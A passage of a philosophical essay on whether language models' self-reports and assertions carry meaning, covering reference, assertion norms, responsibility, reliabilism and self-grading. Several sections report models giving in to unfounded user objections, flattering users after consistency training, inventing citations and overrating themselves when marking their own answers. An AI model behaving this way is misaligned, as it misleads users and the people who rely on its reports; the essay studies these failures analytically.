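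Lederman and Mahowald treat invented names as some evidence that models have such attitudes. The strength of that evidence depends on how sure one is that the names refer. Under interpretationism, what a model intends depends on its behaviour as a whole, so its own account of its intentions has no automatic priority. If GPT-4 said that it had meant Robespierre by "Marion Starlight" but went on to give Starlight the rest of Saint-Just's biography, the biography would count against the statement.

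### Meaning as a place in a network of inferences

Another view that does without intentions locates meaning in the relations between sentences. *Do Large Language Models Advocate for Inferentialism?* (Arai and Tsugawa, 2024) applies the philosopher Robert Brandom's theory that a sentence's meaning is its role in inference, within a social practice of giving reasons. Most of these inferences aren't steps in formal logic. For example, people go from "This is an apple" to "This is a fruit" without first stating that all apples are fruits. Arai and Tsugawa think models learn such steps directly from text.

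Arai and Tsugawa explain reference in a similar way. "Morgenstern" and "Abendstern", German names for the morning star and the evening star, count as names for the same thing because speakers can infer a sentence with either name from the same sentence with the other. A pronoun gets its meaning from an earlier phrase. They show that in one part of BERT, attention connects "it" with "that" and "pig" in "That pig is grunting, so it must be happy". This single example illustrates the idea more than it tests it. They also acknowledge that Brandom's theory fits language models poorly in some respects. For example, the theory deals in separate propositions, while a network processes continuous vectors.

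Arai and Tsugawa propose that truth for a model is a matter of consensus, which people's ratings of its answers help to establish. If someone replaced "Apples are red" with "Apples are rainbow-colored" throughout the training text, they expect the model would adopt the new claim, and they infer that it has no access to truth except through people. But Stone and Stojnić cite evidence that raters often prefer an answer that convincingly supports a user's mistake. If ratings settled what was true, a false answer could become true because raters preferred it. Mandelkern and Linzen can say instead that the model trained on the altered text is wrong about apples.

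Jerry Fodor and Ernest Lepore raised a different objection to theories of this kind. A person may infer that a brown cow is dangerous, but this inference has nothing to do with what "brown" and "cow" mean. Arai and Tsugawa reply, following W. V. Quine, that there is no clean division between truths about meaning and truths about the world. A model certainly receives no labels that separate them. However, if every inference contributes to meaning, a model that connects Peano with the incompleteness proof doesn't mean quite what we mean by "Peano", so it is hard to say that the model is wrong about the man we are talking about.

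### What speakers know about their own meaning

Luke doesn't know the history of the name "Peano", but we would normally accept his word that he meant Peano. If that history helps to determine what he meant, it is puzzling that he doesn't have to investigate it first.

Donald Davidson's answer, in "First Person Authority" (1984), starts from a difference between speakers and listeners. Suppose a woman says "Wagner died happy". A listener has to work out what she means from evidence, and may get it wrong. If she is asked when her sentence is true, she can do no better than say it is true if and only if Wagner died happy. The listener can't assume that this answer would be correct in his own words, because she may use the words differently. But she can't be generally wrong about what her own words mean, since their meaning depends on how she regularly uses them. Listeners therefore have to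 presume that a speaker usually knows what she means, or they could not interpret her at all.

In "Individualism and Self-Knowledge" (1988), Tyler Burge considers judgements about what one is currently thinking. If I judge that I am thinking that water is wet, the thought about water is part of my judgement. Whatever makes it a thought about water, rather than about the liquid on Twin Earth, does the same for the judgement, so I can be right without knowing any chemistry. But this guarantee covers only a thought I am having now. The question "What did you mean?" is about an earlier thought, which I have to remember.

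Suppose a model replies, "By 'Peano' I mean Peano." If Mandelkern and Linzen are right, both occurrences of the name have the same history, so they refer to the same man. They treat Luke's belief that "Peano" refers to Peano as trivial. Nearly any speaker could say the same about nearly any name, and so could a short program that copied names into the template "By '…' I mean …". A model without intentions would be wrong to say "I mean Peano" but could still be right to say "'Peano' refers to Peano". The user learns nothing from either reply about how the model came to use the name.

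Davidson's argument doesn't give the model much more. It justifies a presumption in favour of speakers whose use of words is regular enough to interpret. A user has to read the rest of what a model writes to check whether its use of words is regular.

### Replies that could be wrong

Suppose that a model has written "Kim won't eat the kiwi" and, when asked, says that it meant the bird. This reply rules out the fruit, which was another available reading. It would be a poor account of the sentence if the previous paragraph had described Kim's fruit bowl. It also limits what the model can consistently write next, since a later sentence in which Kim peels the kiwi would contradict that explanation.

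A user can rely on such a reply if the model keeps to that meaning from then on, but this doesn't show that the reply correctly reports what happened when the model wrote the sentence. Once the reply is in the conversation, the model is more likely to use the word for the bird in later sentences, even if nothing had favoured that meaning before. The model may in effect have chosen a meaning when the user asked, as people sometimes do.

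An informative reply can also show whether two parties disagree about a fact or are using a word differently. Speakers normally defer to others about what a word means, so an unusual use is normally a mistake. A woman who calls an elm a beech is wrong about the tree, and saying afterwards that her word "beech" covers elms doesn't make her right. But a speaker can openly give a word a special use, as Kripke does when he names his aardvark, and others should then judge what he says by that use.

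In *A Benchmark for the Detection of Metalinguistic Disagreements*, Allen and Groth (2025) looked for disagreements about the meaning of words in a test of factual accuracy. They took 250 statements from Wikidata, a database that records facts as a subject, a relation and an object, such as "chocolate, made from material, sugar". They gave nine models each statement with a matching Wikipedia summary and asked for a verdict and an explanation. The models rejected between 10% and 50% of the statements. GPT-4o then judged whether the explanation for each rejection showed a disagreement about the meaning of a term, and found one in 219 of the 554 rejections, or about 40%.

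Claude 3 Haiku, for instance, rejected the statement about chocolate because sugar is an added ingredient and not a primary one. If it uses "made from" only for primary ingredients, correcting its facts about chocolate would be pointless, and the user should define the relation instead. If it doesn't use the phrase that way, its answer is wrong. The 40% figure is tentative, since Allen and Groth did not have people check GPT-4o's judgements, and they say that some of these cases could be ordinary errors.

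They ran the experiment in July 2024, on models that are now old, but their examples suggest a test that would work on any model. Claude 3 Haiku also denied that James II of England was "followed by" Mary II, saying that she had replaced him after he lost the throne. One could ask it whether Edward II, who lost the throne to his son in 1327, was followed by Edward III. If it says no, and gives similar answers about other deposed kings, it is probably using "followed by" in a narrow sense. If it says yes, its explanation about Mary II doesn't describe how it uses the phrase, and its original answer looks like a mistake.

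## The view that justifying a claim means taking responsibility for it

A model that correctly names Gödel can cite his 1931 paper in support, but some philosophers deny that the model has justified what it wrote. They think a speaker justifies a claim by answering for it to other people, and they doubt that a model can answer for anything.

### Knowledge as a place among reasons

This view goes back to Wilfrid Sellars's essay *Empiricism and the Philosophy of Mind* (1956). Sellars wrote that when we say someone knows something, we are placing her state in "the logical space of reasons", where people justify what they say, rather than describing it as we might describe her temperature.

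Sellars tested the idea on a simple report, "This is green". He set two conditions for such a report to express knowledge. First, the report must have authority, which means that others can infer from the speaker's making it that something green is there. Second, the speaker must recognise this authority, so she has to know that when she says "This is green" in normal conditions, there is usually something green in front of her. A device that played a recording of the words whenever it detected green light could meet the first condition but not the second.

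Sellars's successors disagree about how much a speaker must know about her own reliability. Robert Brandom would let her reliability count in her favour to some extent even if she can't cite it, while McDowell (2018), in *Sellars and the Space of Reasons*, argues that this concession is unnecessary.

Brandom, in *The Centrality of Sellars' Two-Ply Account of Observation*, compares a person who reports red things with a parrot trained to squawk "That's red" at them. The parrot may be just as reliable, but it doesn't treat "red" as following from "scarlet" or as ruling out "green", so it can't use the squawk as a reason for anything else. When the person says "That's red", she takes on a commitment. Others may draw conclusions from her claim and ask her to back it up. If she can, she is entitled to the commitment.

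Brandom thinks of conversation as a kind of scorekeeping, in which each participant keeps track of what the others are committed and entitled to. Suppose Luke says that Peano proved arithmetic incomplete. A listener who knows that Peano was Italian will count Luke as committed to the claim that an Italian proved this, even if Luke has no idea where Peano came from. If she knows that Gödel proved it, she will also count Luke as not entitled to either claim. When she tells him so, he should give a better reason or withdraw his claim.

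A speaker can also withhold a commitment. In an example from Sellars, John sells ties in a shop, where he keeps mistaking blue ties for green ones under the new electric lights. He learns to say "It looks green" instead of "It is green." On Brandom's reading, John is still inclined to call the tie green but declines to endorse the claim. Chatbots often write "it seems" too, but this withholds a commitment only if the same sentence without "it seems" would have made one.

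Sparrow and Flenady (2025), in *The Testimony Gap*, use another of Brandom's examples to show that commitments extend to actions. A two-year-old walks confidently into a room and says "The house is on fire", but doesn't grab her favourite toy and run. She can't really mean what she says, because she doesn't understand what it commits her to do.

Sparrow and Flenady make a similar point about ChatGPT, which can write that red things are coloured but can't stop when a traffic light turns red. This seems to be a limit of its equipment, since driverless cars stop at red lights and developers already connect language models to tools that run programs and edit files. If a model writes that the error is in one file and then edits a different one, it is behaving like the child, but if it edits the file it named, it has acted on what it wrote. Sparrow and Flenady also argue that ChatGPT can't be held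 responsible if it fails to stop, and their main argument rests on this.

### The testimony gap

Their argument has four steps:

1. To assert something is to perform an act for which one is responsible.
2. Machines can't be held responsible for what they do.
3. So machines don't assert anything, and their outputs do not by themselves give anyone a reason to believe or do something.
4. An output gives such a reason only if one or more people accept responsibility for it.

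Philosophers speak of a responsibility gap when a machine does harm and no person can fairly be blamed. Sparrow and Flenady call the corresponding problem about belief the testimony gap. They point out that a weapon that chooses whom to kill is hardly worse than a program that lists targets for soldiers who then routinely attack them. The program only "tells" the soldiers something, but they rely on a statement that nobody may be able to take responsibility for.

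The first step fits ordinary conversation well. People lose credibility when they make careless claims, and a doctor can lose her licence over a negligent diagnosis. But "responsible" can mean either that a speaker owes others her reasons or that she is open to blame and punishment. If a ten-year-old says that the shop is shut, we can ask him how he knows, and he should take it back if he was only guessing. He has clearly asserted something, although few people would call him a full moral agent. Sparrow and Flenady ask their readers to grant only that machines are not full moral agents, and it doesn't follow from this that machines can't assert.

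Sellars gives this view less support than one might expect. He distinguished a report that someone makes to someone else, which is an action, from a report in a technical sense, which need not be an action. A report in the technical sense can be correct because it belongs to a pattern of behaviour that a community has good reason to support. He wanted the speaker to recognise the authority of her report, but someone could do that without being a person it would be appropriate to punish.

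Sparrow and Flenady support the second step partly by quoting philosophers who agree with it, but these philosophers have different reasons. Johnson denies that computers can be moral agents because they have no mental states, a premise that Hattiangadi and Schoubye's case against meaning also depends on. Véliz regards algorithms as tools. Hakli and Mäkelä report a majority view that concerns only present-day robots.

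Sparrow and Flenady's own reason concerns bodies. To hold someone responsible, we must be able to tell remorse from irritation at being caught, which we do by looking at faces and listening to voices. They ask what it would mean for something that looked like a filing cabinet to feel remorse. Their argument shows why we might never be sure that a machine felt remorse, but they draw the stronger conclusion that the question has no content. Izzy, the man in the sensory deprivation chamber who communicates only through a screen, is a difficult case for that conclusion. His correspondents can't see or hear him, but they could sensibly wonder whether he was sorry. Sparrow and Flenady could reply that someone might open the chamber and look at his face.

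The third step is plausible only if "reason" is understood narrowly. Brandom agrees that a listener can infer from the parrot's squawk that something red is nearby, as she could from a light sensor. But when a person says "That's red", the listener can use the claim itself as a premise, whereas with the parrot she starts from the fact that it squawked and relies on a correlation. So a model's output can be evidence without being testimony. Sparrow and Flenady accept that someone can observe a machine over time, find that its outputs match the facts and form beliefs on that basis, but they add that the responsibility is then hers.

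This makes it unclear how much the fourth step requires. A forester can learn a tree's age from its rings without anyone vouching for the tree. If it is enough that the forester accepts responsibility for her own conclusion, then a user who has checked a model's record can close the testimony gap by herself, and the fourth step requires little more than that she have some basis for trusting the model.

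The argument applies more to people who rely on a model without checking it. Someone else, such as the manufacturer or a regulator, then has to vouch for the model. Sparrow and Flenady argue that "the machine said so" may excuse such a person for a mistake but does not justify the claim. She needs reasons for thinking the machine reliable, and the community has to judge whether she is qualified to give them. They compare this with common law, where a later judge can always overturn an earlier ruling, and conclude that the gap in justification can be "plastered over" but never filled. They also warn against simply naming somebody as responsible, because a clerk who has to sign off a model's outputs without any means of checking them may be blamed for claims she never made.

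### When one may assert something

There are also rules about when a speaker may assert something, and philosophers disagree about what they are. Williams and Bayne (2024), in *Chatting with Bots*, list the main candidates:

- The knowledge norm permits a speaker to assert that p only if she knows that p.
- The belief norm permits it only if she believes that p.
- The justification norm permits it only if she is justified in believing that p.
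- The truth norm permits it only if p is true.

Luke believes that Peano proved arithmetic incomplete, so he meets the belief norm. He may also meet the justification norm, since he read the claim in an article. He breaks the knowledge and truth norms because the claim is false. The belief norm would explain why it is odd to say "It is raining, but I don't believe that it is". Sentences of this kind are known as Moore's paradox, and experimenters have also presented them to language models.

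If a model has no beliefs, even its true sentence about Gödel meets only the truth norm, because knowledge is normally taken to require belief. It seems more natural to say that the other three norms don't apply to models than that models break them with everything they write. A speaking clock that runs slow gives the wrong time, but it hasn't broken a norm about asserting only what one knows. Luke has still made an assertion, though a bad one, because the norms apply to him. Much of the dispute about chatbots is therefore about what it takes for the norms to apply.

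Butlin and Viebahn, whose account Williams and Bayne discuss, think a speaker has to be open to sanctions. This means that others must keep track of its credibility, it must be sensitive to their doing so, and losing credibility must be bad for it. They argue that users can keep track of a chatbot's credibility and that training on human ratings may make it sensitive to their judgements. But they see little reason to think that current chatbots have interests that a bad reputation could harm. They imagine a thermometer with a complaints button that cleans and recalibrates itself after enough complaints, even though losing credibility isn't bad for it.

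### The edge of assertion

Williams and Bayne think chatbots are neither full asserters nor mere instruments, and they give three reasons for taking chatbot assertion seriously. Developers tune chatbots to be informative, so giving true information is arguably part of what their outputs are for. Chatbots also seem to use words for different purposes, and a false sentence in a short story doesn't worry us the way it would in an answer about history. Finally, chatbots defend their claims, explain them and retract them when shown to be wrong, as we expect people to do.

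The case against treating chatbots as asserters rests on doubts about whether they understand what they write, have beliefs and intentions, keep track of what their audience thinks, and fall under the norms of assertion. Williams and Bayne reply that these doubts mostly show that chatbots have the relevant capacities only in part. They compare chatbots with a toddler who answers "zoo!" when asked what she did today. She may have only a partial grasp of what a zoo is, and nobody would hold her to her answer as they would an adult. Williams and Bayne call her a proto-asserter because she is on the way to making assertions, much as a child who manages a few steps with help is on the way to walking. They don't claim that chatbots are like toddlers in other ways or will develop as toddlers do.

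Williams and Bayne draw some of their evidence from the internal states of models. They cite a study by Marks and Tegmark of two models from the LLaMA family, which found directions in the hidden states that tracked whether an input statement was true. Shifting the hidden states along these directions made the models treat false statements as true, and vice versa. Williams and Bayne call such states "somewhat belief-like". They are more tentative about intentions. Their evidence there is that some internal states represent a task, such as translating into Spanish, and can start or stop it.

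A simpler view might be that a chatbot speaks for somebody else. Nickel gives the example of a father who sends his eight-year-old daughter to buy flour. She says the words, but he is making the request. Williams and Bayne object that usually nobody is in the father's position when someone talks to a general-purpose chatbot, since no person has chosen or approved the sentences. Sparrow and Flenady's proposal faces the same difficulty, because a company can vouch for a chatbot's general reliability but hardly for each of the millions of sentences it writes.

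The main objection to proto-assertion is that assertion may not come in degrees. Green and Michel compare it with promising and betting, and one can't half make a bet. Williams and Bayne reply with the example of the toddler, and it is hard to believe that she becomes an asserter at one definite moment. But a mother who hears "zoo!" would probably treat the word as good evidence of where her daughter went and still check with the childminder before relying on it. If chatbots are proto-asserters in this sense, Sparrow and Flenady's practical advice could remain almost unchanged.

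### Following a rule or only conforming to one

Gubelmann argues in a 2024 paper that speech acts are beyond language models "for now". According to Williams and Bayne, who cite the paper, he argues this on the grounds that the models have no intentions or interests of their own. Both reasons concern what current systems lack, so they might not apply to a different kind of system.

Sambrotta (2026), in *Commentary on "LLMs and the Logical Space of Reasons"*, denies that models are even partly asserters. He thinks a proto-asserter must be partly sensitive to norms of inference, while a model responds only to statistics about which tokens go together. In his view, a model that writes "whales are mammals, so they are warm-blooded" conforms to a rule without following it. He calls such outputs simulations of assertion, or "degenerate speech acts".

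The distinction is a good one, but it doesn't by itself show which side models are on. Sellars, who also drew it, pointed out that thunder regularly comes after lightning without following a rule. Someone follows a rule only if her knowledge or belief that the circumstances are of a certain kind helps bring about what she does. This can be tested to some extent. If a model's answer depends on an internal state that tracks whether a statement is true, as Marks and Tegmark's results suggest, its behaviour meets part of Sellars's condition. Sambrotta appeals to token statistics, but these describe how the model was trained and leave open what states the training produced.

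He also contrasts training with the way children learn to speak. An adult who corrects a child treats the child as having made a commitment and as answerable for it. *If God Looked Into AIs*, an earlier paper by Sambrotta, allowed that models could be trained to follow rules of inference, but only to the extent that they are held accountable for what they produce. It is not obvious what holding a model accountable would involve. People already challenge chatbots, correct them and demand explanations, and developers use people's ratings to change how the models behave.

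Brandom's theory could support either side. He holds that whether someone has a status such as "good chess player" depends on recognition by others whom she recognises as able to judge. Because recognition has to be mutual, people could not bring chatbots into the practice simply by treating them as members. The chatbots would also have to recognise people, and Sambrotta would deny that a model recognises anyone.

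Marchettoni (2025), in *There Are No Aliens in the Space of Reasons*, also starts from Brandom but reaches the opposite conclusion to Sambrotta's. He argues that an AI system belongs among reasoners if it can take part in what Brandom calls the game of giving and asking for reasons, and that the extreme complexity of neural networks is no obstacle. He seems right about complexity, since nobody has to understand a person's brain to ask for her reasons. The harder question is whether playing the game only requires producing relevant reasons and responding well to objections, which can be measured, or also requires owing those reasons to someone, in which case good performance may not be enough.

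### Answers under challenge

A committed speaker should keep a correct answer when someone objects without giving a reason, and withdraw a wrong answer when someone provides evidence against it. Leighton's *Do LLMs Speak?* illustrates withdrawal with an exchange in which a model says that the capital of Australia is Sydney, the user says that it is Canberra, and the model apologises and agrees.

This looks like proper correction, but a model that agreed with every objection would write the same apology. One would also have to tell a model that had correctly answered "Canberra" that the capital is Sydney. An experiment therefore needs two measures:

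- the holding rate, the share of correct answers that the model keeps after an objection without evidence;
- the withdrawal rate, the share of wrong answers that it gives up when shown good evidence.

A model that never changes its answer has a holding rate of 100% and a withdrawal rate of 0%, and one that always gives in has the reverse. Only a model with high rates on both is distinguishing good objections from bad ones. Because models choose tokens at random, some answers will change even without an objection, so experimenters need a comparison group in which the user merely repeats the question. They should also try objections that come with false evidence, such as an invented citation, because a model could otherwise score well by giving in to anything that looks like a source.

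A model can be right to become less sure after a bare objection. Suppose a model answers 90 questions out of 100 correctly, and users object to 10% of its right answers and 60% of its wrong ones. They will object to 9 right answers and 6 wrong ones. An answer that draws an objection therefore has a 60% chance of being right, down from 90%, so the model should keep it but express less confidence. If an experimenter objects to every answer, the objections carry no information and the chance stays at 90%. A model can't easily tell which situation it is in, which may excuse some loss of confidence in experiments but wouldn't excuse changing its answer to Sydney.

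Raters often prefer answers that support a user's mistake, which is some reason to expect models to give in too easily, but how often this happens has to be measured for each model. A model could have high rates on both measures and still lack the separate skill of finding an error that nobody has pointed out.

### Whether consistency would be enough

If a model did very well on such a test, Leighton would call it norm-sensitive, meaning that it adjusts its behaviour to the norms of conversation. He distinguishes this from being norm-responsible, which requires a speaker to recognise the norms as binding on her and her claims as her own. He thinks current models are norm-sensitive and contribute to the exchange of reasons, but are not responsible for anything they contribute.

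Leighton's evidence is that corrections don't last. In a new conversation, the model may answer "Sydney" again. But a man who can't form new memories may also repeat a mistake an hour after being corrected, and he still makes an assertion each time. In reply to a similar point about models with stored memories, Leighton says that retrieving an earlier statement is different from owning it. To own it, a system would have to identify the statement as its own, treat it as limiting what it can say later, and defend or revise it when a later statement conflicts with it. Most of this is behaviour that developers could train and experimenters could test. Leighton says that better training won't close the gap, but he also limits his claims to current systems, and it is hard to see what evidence would convince him that a later system had closed it.

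Sparrow and Flenady would still consider perfect consistency an imitation, because the model couldn't be blamed if it failed. Sambrotta would agree, since he thinks no performance can establish that a system has commitments. For Williams and Bayne, consistency would bring a model closer to full assertion. On Marchettoni's view, consistency could be a large part of what is required.

The disagreement matters less when listeners want assurance than when they need a mistake put right. A speaker's responsibility gives her listeners some assurance that she has taken care, because she has something to lose. It also gives them someone to turn to if she is wrong. A model's record of keeping right answers and withdrawing wrong ones could provide much of the same assurance, even if the model has nothing to lose, but it can't give listeners someone to turn to. Green and Michel describe a police department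 that uses an AI system to issue traffic fines and endorses whatever it issues. A driver who is fined by mistake needs the department to cancel the fine and repay her, however rarely the system makes mistakes.

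## The view that only measured reliability counts

Sparrow and Flenady allow that a user can rely on a machine whose record she has checked. On a fourth view, a checked record is all she needs. A thermometer has no intentions and nobody can hold it responsible, but a nurse can rely on it because someone has compared its readings with known temperatures. Likewise, if a model writes that it is 95% sure, we should treat the figure as a reading and find out how often the model is right when it gives that figure.

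One attraction of this view is that it doesn't require settling whether a model has intentions or can owe anyone a reason, which philosophers may never agree on. Anyone with an answer key can count a model's mistakes. A model's stated confidence can also be useful without meaning what it would mean coming from a person. Suppose a model is right 70% of the time when it writes "95% sure" and 30% of the time when it writes "80% sure". Taken literally, both figures are much too high. But a user who has seen the record can read "95%" as 70% and "80%" as 30%, as she would correct for a thermometer that always reads two degrees high. The figure would be useless to her if the model wrote "95%" just as often when it was wrong as when it was right.

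### Justification without a defence

The philosophical theory closest to this view is reliabilism. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reliabilist Epistemology* (2008) traces it partly to David Armstrong, who compared a belief that reliably indicates the truth to a thermometer. Goldman's *What Is Justified Belief?* (1979) gives the best-known version, which holds that a belief is justified if the process that caused it tends to produce true beliefs. We call beliefs unjustified when they come from wishful thinking, guesswork or hasty generalisation, which often lead to error, and justified when they come from perception, memory or good reasoning, which mostly lead to truths. Justification also comes in degrees that seem to follow reliability. Someone who saw a mountain goat clearly from 30 yards is better justified in believing that she saw one than someone who glimpsed it from far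 away.

Goldman thinks a belief can be justified even if the believer can't defend it or doesn't know that it is justified. Suppose a woman formed a belief on excellent evidence and still holds it, but has forgotten the evidence. She may have nothing to say if we ask her to justify the belief. Goldman thinks it can still be justified, because good evidence produced it and memory preserved it.

This view separates the reliability of a model's answers from the reliability of the reasons it gives for them, which the demand for reasons conflates. A model might be highly reliable about who proved which theorem but very unreliable about where it learned this. Its invented citations would then be a reason to ignore its citations, but not its answers.

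Goldman's reliabilism is about beliefs, which models may not have, but we can apply it to the user instead. She forms a belief by reading the model's text and taking account of the stated confidence, and this process has its own error rate. If that rate is low enough, her belief is justified, even if Hattiangadi and Schoubye are right that the text is meaningless. They left open what could justify her belief, and reliabilism offers an answer.

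This view may count too many beliefs as justified. Laurence BonJour imagined Norman, a perfectly reliable clairvoyant who has no evidence that he has this power or that anyone could. One day Norman finds himself believing that the President is in New York. Most people who hear the story think his belief is unjustified, although the process behind it is reliable. A user who trusts a very accurate chatbot without knowing anything about its record seems to be in much the same position.

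Reliabilists have several replies to BonJour, but anyone who wants to treat self-reports as instrument readings can add a requirement to Goldman's. The process must be reliable, and someone must have measured how reliable it is. This resembles Sellars's requirement that a speaker recognise the authority of her own reports, except that it applies to the people who use the reports. A device that plays "This is green" whenever it detects green light is then acceptable, provided its listeners know how well it works.

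### What the record has to cover

Only a type of process can have an error rate, since a single answer is either right or wrong. Every answer belongs to many types, and this causes what philosophers call the generality problem. In a standard example, Smith looks out of his window on a sunny afternoon and comes to believe there is a maple tree near his house. The relevant process could be perception, vision, or seeing a maple in good light, and each may have a different error rate. Goldman noticed that a type defined so narrowly that it has only one instance will be either completely reliable or completely unreliable.

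A model's measured reliability also depends on which questions are counted together. Suppose a model answers 1,000 questions about mathematics, of which 900 are routine and 100 are about obscure parts of the subject's history. It gets 99% of the routine ones right and 40% of the others, or about 93% overall. That overall figure would badly mislead a user with a question about the obscure history. The tester therefore has to define the range of questions in advance, by features that a user can recognise without knowing the answers. The range should also be wide enough to contain many cases, because if a model is right on 90 of 100 questions, its true rate could still easily be six points higher or lower.

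The tester also needs a record of right and wrong answers that comes from somewhere other than the model, and this record goes out of date. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports Frise's point that a process's reliability can change over time, as when weather forecasting became more reliable over twenty years. A new version of a model is a new instrument, even if it keeps the old name, so someone has to test it again. An unchanged model also needs a new test if people start asking it different things. *Epistemic Circularity* (Alston 1986) defines reliability as a tendency to produce true beliefs in the situations in which a source normally functions. By that standard, a high score on tidy examination questions is only indirect evidence of how reliably a model answers the muddled questions that users actually ask.

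### The driver and the fuel gauge

All this testing is expensive, and it would be convenient if a model could establish its own reliability. Jonathan Vogel's story of Roxanne, from 2000, shows what can go wrong. Roxanne drives a car and believes whatever its fuel gauge shows, though she has never checked the gauge. She reasons as follows:

1. She sees that the gauge reads "Full".
2. She concludes that the tank is full.
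3. She puts these together and infers that the gauge is right on this occasion.
4. She does the same every day. After ten days the gauge has a perfect record, so she concludes that it is reliable.

Titelbaum stresses in *Tell Me You Love Me* that the gauge is reliable but that Roxanne has no justification for believing or denying this. Her conclusion that the gauge is reliable is therefore true, but she would have reached it just as easily if the gauge had always read a quarter of a tank too high.

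Vogel used the story against reliabilism, under which every step seems justified. Roxanne's first two beliefs are justified because her eyesight and the gauge are both reliable, and the rest is ordinary deduction and induction. Reliabilism would then imply that she can justifiably conclude that her gauge works without ever comparing it with anything else.

Philosophers agree more widely that Roxanne has gone wrong than on which rule she has broken. One proposal is that she has conducted a "no lose investigation", one that could never have counted against the gauge. Weisberg proposes banning a kind of feedback, in which someone draws intermediate conclusions from her evidence and then treats them as stronger support for a further conclusion than the evidence itself provides. Roxanne's evidence is a series of gauge readings, which by themselves give little support to the claim that the gauge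 is accurate. They seem to give more only once she has used them to draw conclusions about the tank. Douven and Kelp reply in *Proper bootstrapping* (2013) that a complete ban on such reasoning goes too far, and that modest restrictions are enough to protect reliabilism from the argument.

Stewart Cohen pointed out in 2002 that the problem affects any theory, not only reliabilism, on which a source can give us knowledge before we know that the source is reliable. In his example, a father wants to buy a red table for his son, who worries that the table in the shop might be white with red lights shining on it. The father replies that the table looks red, so it is red, so it isn't a white table under red lights. In a passage quoted in *First Reflections on the Problem of Easy Knowledge*, Cohen finds it "very implausible" that the father could come to know this by such reasoning. A white table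 under red lights would also look red, so the table's appearance can't help to rule out that possibility.

The father's reply seems too easy even when his son has raised no doubt. *The Problem of Easy Knowledge* describes a later version of the story, which Cohen changed to rule out the son's doubt as the explanation. In this version the son accepts that his father knows the table isn't white, and is only curious about how he knows.

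The obvious remedy, requiring us to know that a source is reliable before it can give us any knowledge, would have kept us from ever learning anything by looking. We learned that our eyes are reliable partly by using them.

### Alston on circular arguments

Alston examined this difficulty for sense perception as a whole. Suppose someone believes there is a goldfinch outside her window. To find out whether she is right, I can look, ask another person to look or install a camera, but somebody has to use their senses. If I check many such beliefs and find that 97% are true, I can argue that perception is reliable. Alston calls this argument epistemically circular, because I have to rely on perception to get the premises. It isn't circular in the usual sense, because the conclusion isn't one of the premises.

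He defends such arguments up to a point. If a perceptual belief can be justified without a prior justification for trusting perception, then my premises are justified and can support the conclusion. But the argument can't rationally persuade someone who doubts that perception is reliable, because she won't accept the premises.

This limit matters for self-reports because a user who asks whether she can trust a model is in the doubter's position, at least about that model. Even if Alston is right, a track record that the model compiled by relying on its own outputs should not persuade her.

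Alston's argument may also seem more acceptable than Roxanne's because perception, unlike a fuel gauge, is plausibly what he calls a basic source, which means that any good argument for its reliability has to use premises that come from it. Roxanne relied on the gauge to check the gauge, although she could have filled the tank and seen how many litres it took.

### When a model marks its own answers

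Suppose a model answers 100 questions, then marks each answer right or wrong by answering the same question again and comparing the results. This is roughly what Roxanne did. The model's check can reveal inconsistency, which hers could not, but it can't reveal a mistake that the model makes every time.

Suppose 70 of the 100 answers are right, and the model approves 63 of these and wrongly rejects 7, an error rate of 10%. The value of its marking then depends on how many of the 30 wrong answers it rejects.

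If its errors in marking are independent of its errors in answering, it will also mismark 10% of the wrong answers, and so approve 3 of them. It approves 66 answers in total, and 63 of these, or 95%, are right. The marking is very useful, since a user who picked an answer without it would have only a 70% chance of getting a right one.

Now suppose that 20 of the 30 wrong answers come from false information that the model relies on again when it marks. It approves those 20 and rejects the other 10. It also approves 63 right answers, so 76% of the 83 answers it approves are right. The marking has hardly helped, although the model gives itself a higher score than before. If it approved everything, as Roxanne did, the user would learn nothing from the marks.

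We can't tell from the marks alone which of these cases we are in, because finding out how often the model approves wrong answers requires knowing which answers are wrong. Independence is more likely for some mistakes than for others. If a model gives "Peano" a probability of only 5% and writes it through an unlucky draw, it will probably write "Gödel" when it tries again. If it gives "Peano" 90%, a second attempt will usually repeat the error. We need experiments to find out how often models catch their own mistakes in practice.

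People have the same problem. A man who misremembers a date will probably misremember it again when he checks his essay from memory. A reference book or a friend who learned the date elsewhere can help, because they can be wrong for different reasons than he is. He can also make a prediction and see whether it comes true. Alston observes that we show some sources to be reliable only by relying on others, and that we can never check all of them at once. But we can check any one of them fairly well.

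A model can get similar help if it has tools. When it runs a program to check a sum, the cause of any mistake in its own total is unlikely to affect the program's arithmetic, though the model may still write the wrong program or misread the result. Users and developers are in an even better position because they don't have to rely on the model's resources.

### Training a model to match its own descriptions

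Besides testing the instrument and then using or discarding it, developers can try to improve it. Pres, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, propose training models to be self-consistent, including with what they say about themselves. Ordinary training scores each response separately. Their method would score groups of responses for consistency, using a function φ that gives, for example, 0 to a consistent group and −1 to an inconsistent one.

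If a model predicts that it would refuse one request but not another, a trainer can give it both requests and compare its responses with the prediction. Training can then change either the prediction or the behaviour so that the two match. The same method could apply to a model's explanations of what it meant. If a model says that "kiwi" in its story meant the bird, the trainer could check whether its continuations of the story also treat the kiwi as a bird. Training on the results would make the explanation a better guide to what the model writes next.

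*Position* argues for a research programme but doesn't test it. Pres and colleagues acknowledge that a model could become consistent just by being so cautious that it never says anything it might contradict, so they want to combine consistency training with the usual rewards for being helpful and specific. They also accept that consistency between behaviour and explanation doesn't guarantee honesty, and they cite a study by Africa and Mani in which consistency training made models more inclined to flatter users.

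The choice of judge creates a further risk. Pres and colleagues suggest that a language model could judge whether two responses are consistent, and that it could even share its parameters with the model being trained. But such a judge might misread a description in the same way as the model that wrote it, and would then approve a mismatch.

Most of these comparisons need no information about the world beyond what the model does. Calibration is different, as Pres and colleagues note. In their version, the model states a probability q that it will answer a question correctly. The trainer then samples N answers and records aᵢ = 1 for each right answer and aᵢ = 0 for each wrong one:

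φ = score(q, (a₁ + … + a_N) / N)

The score is a proper scoring rule, which means that a model gets its highest average score by stating the true probability. One such rule is the negative of the squared difference between the two numbers.

Suppose the question is who proved the incompleteness of arithmetic, and in 20 attempts the model writes "Peano" 18 times and "Gödel" twice. If it predicted that it would write "Peano" 90% of the time, its prediction would be exactly right, but only 10% of its answers are correct. A stated confidence of 90% should therefore score −0.64, while a stated confidence of 10% should score 0. To calculate these scores, the trainer has to know that Gödel proved the theorem. If the model marked its own answers and counted "Peano" as correct, it would mark 90% of them right, and training would reward it for stating 90% confidence when only 10% of its answers were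 correct.

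## Does a model's comment on a sentence match its use of it?

A model needs training to match its own descriptions only if it doesn't already match them. Grammar is a good area for testing how closely it does, because researchers can measure how a model uses grammar without asking it anything.

### Two ways to test a model's grammar

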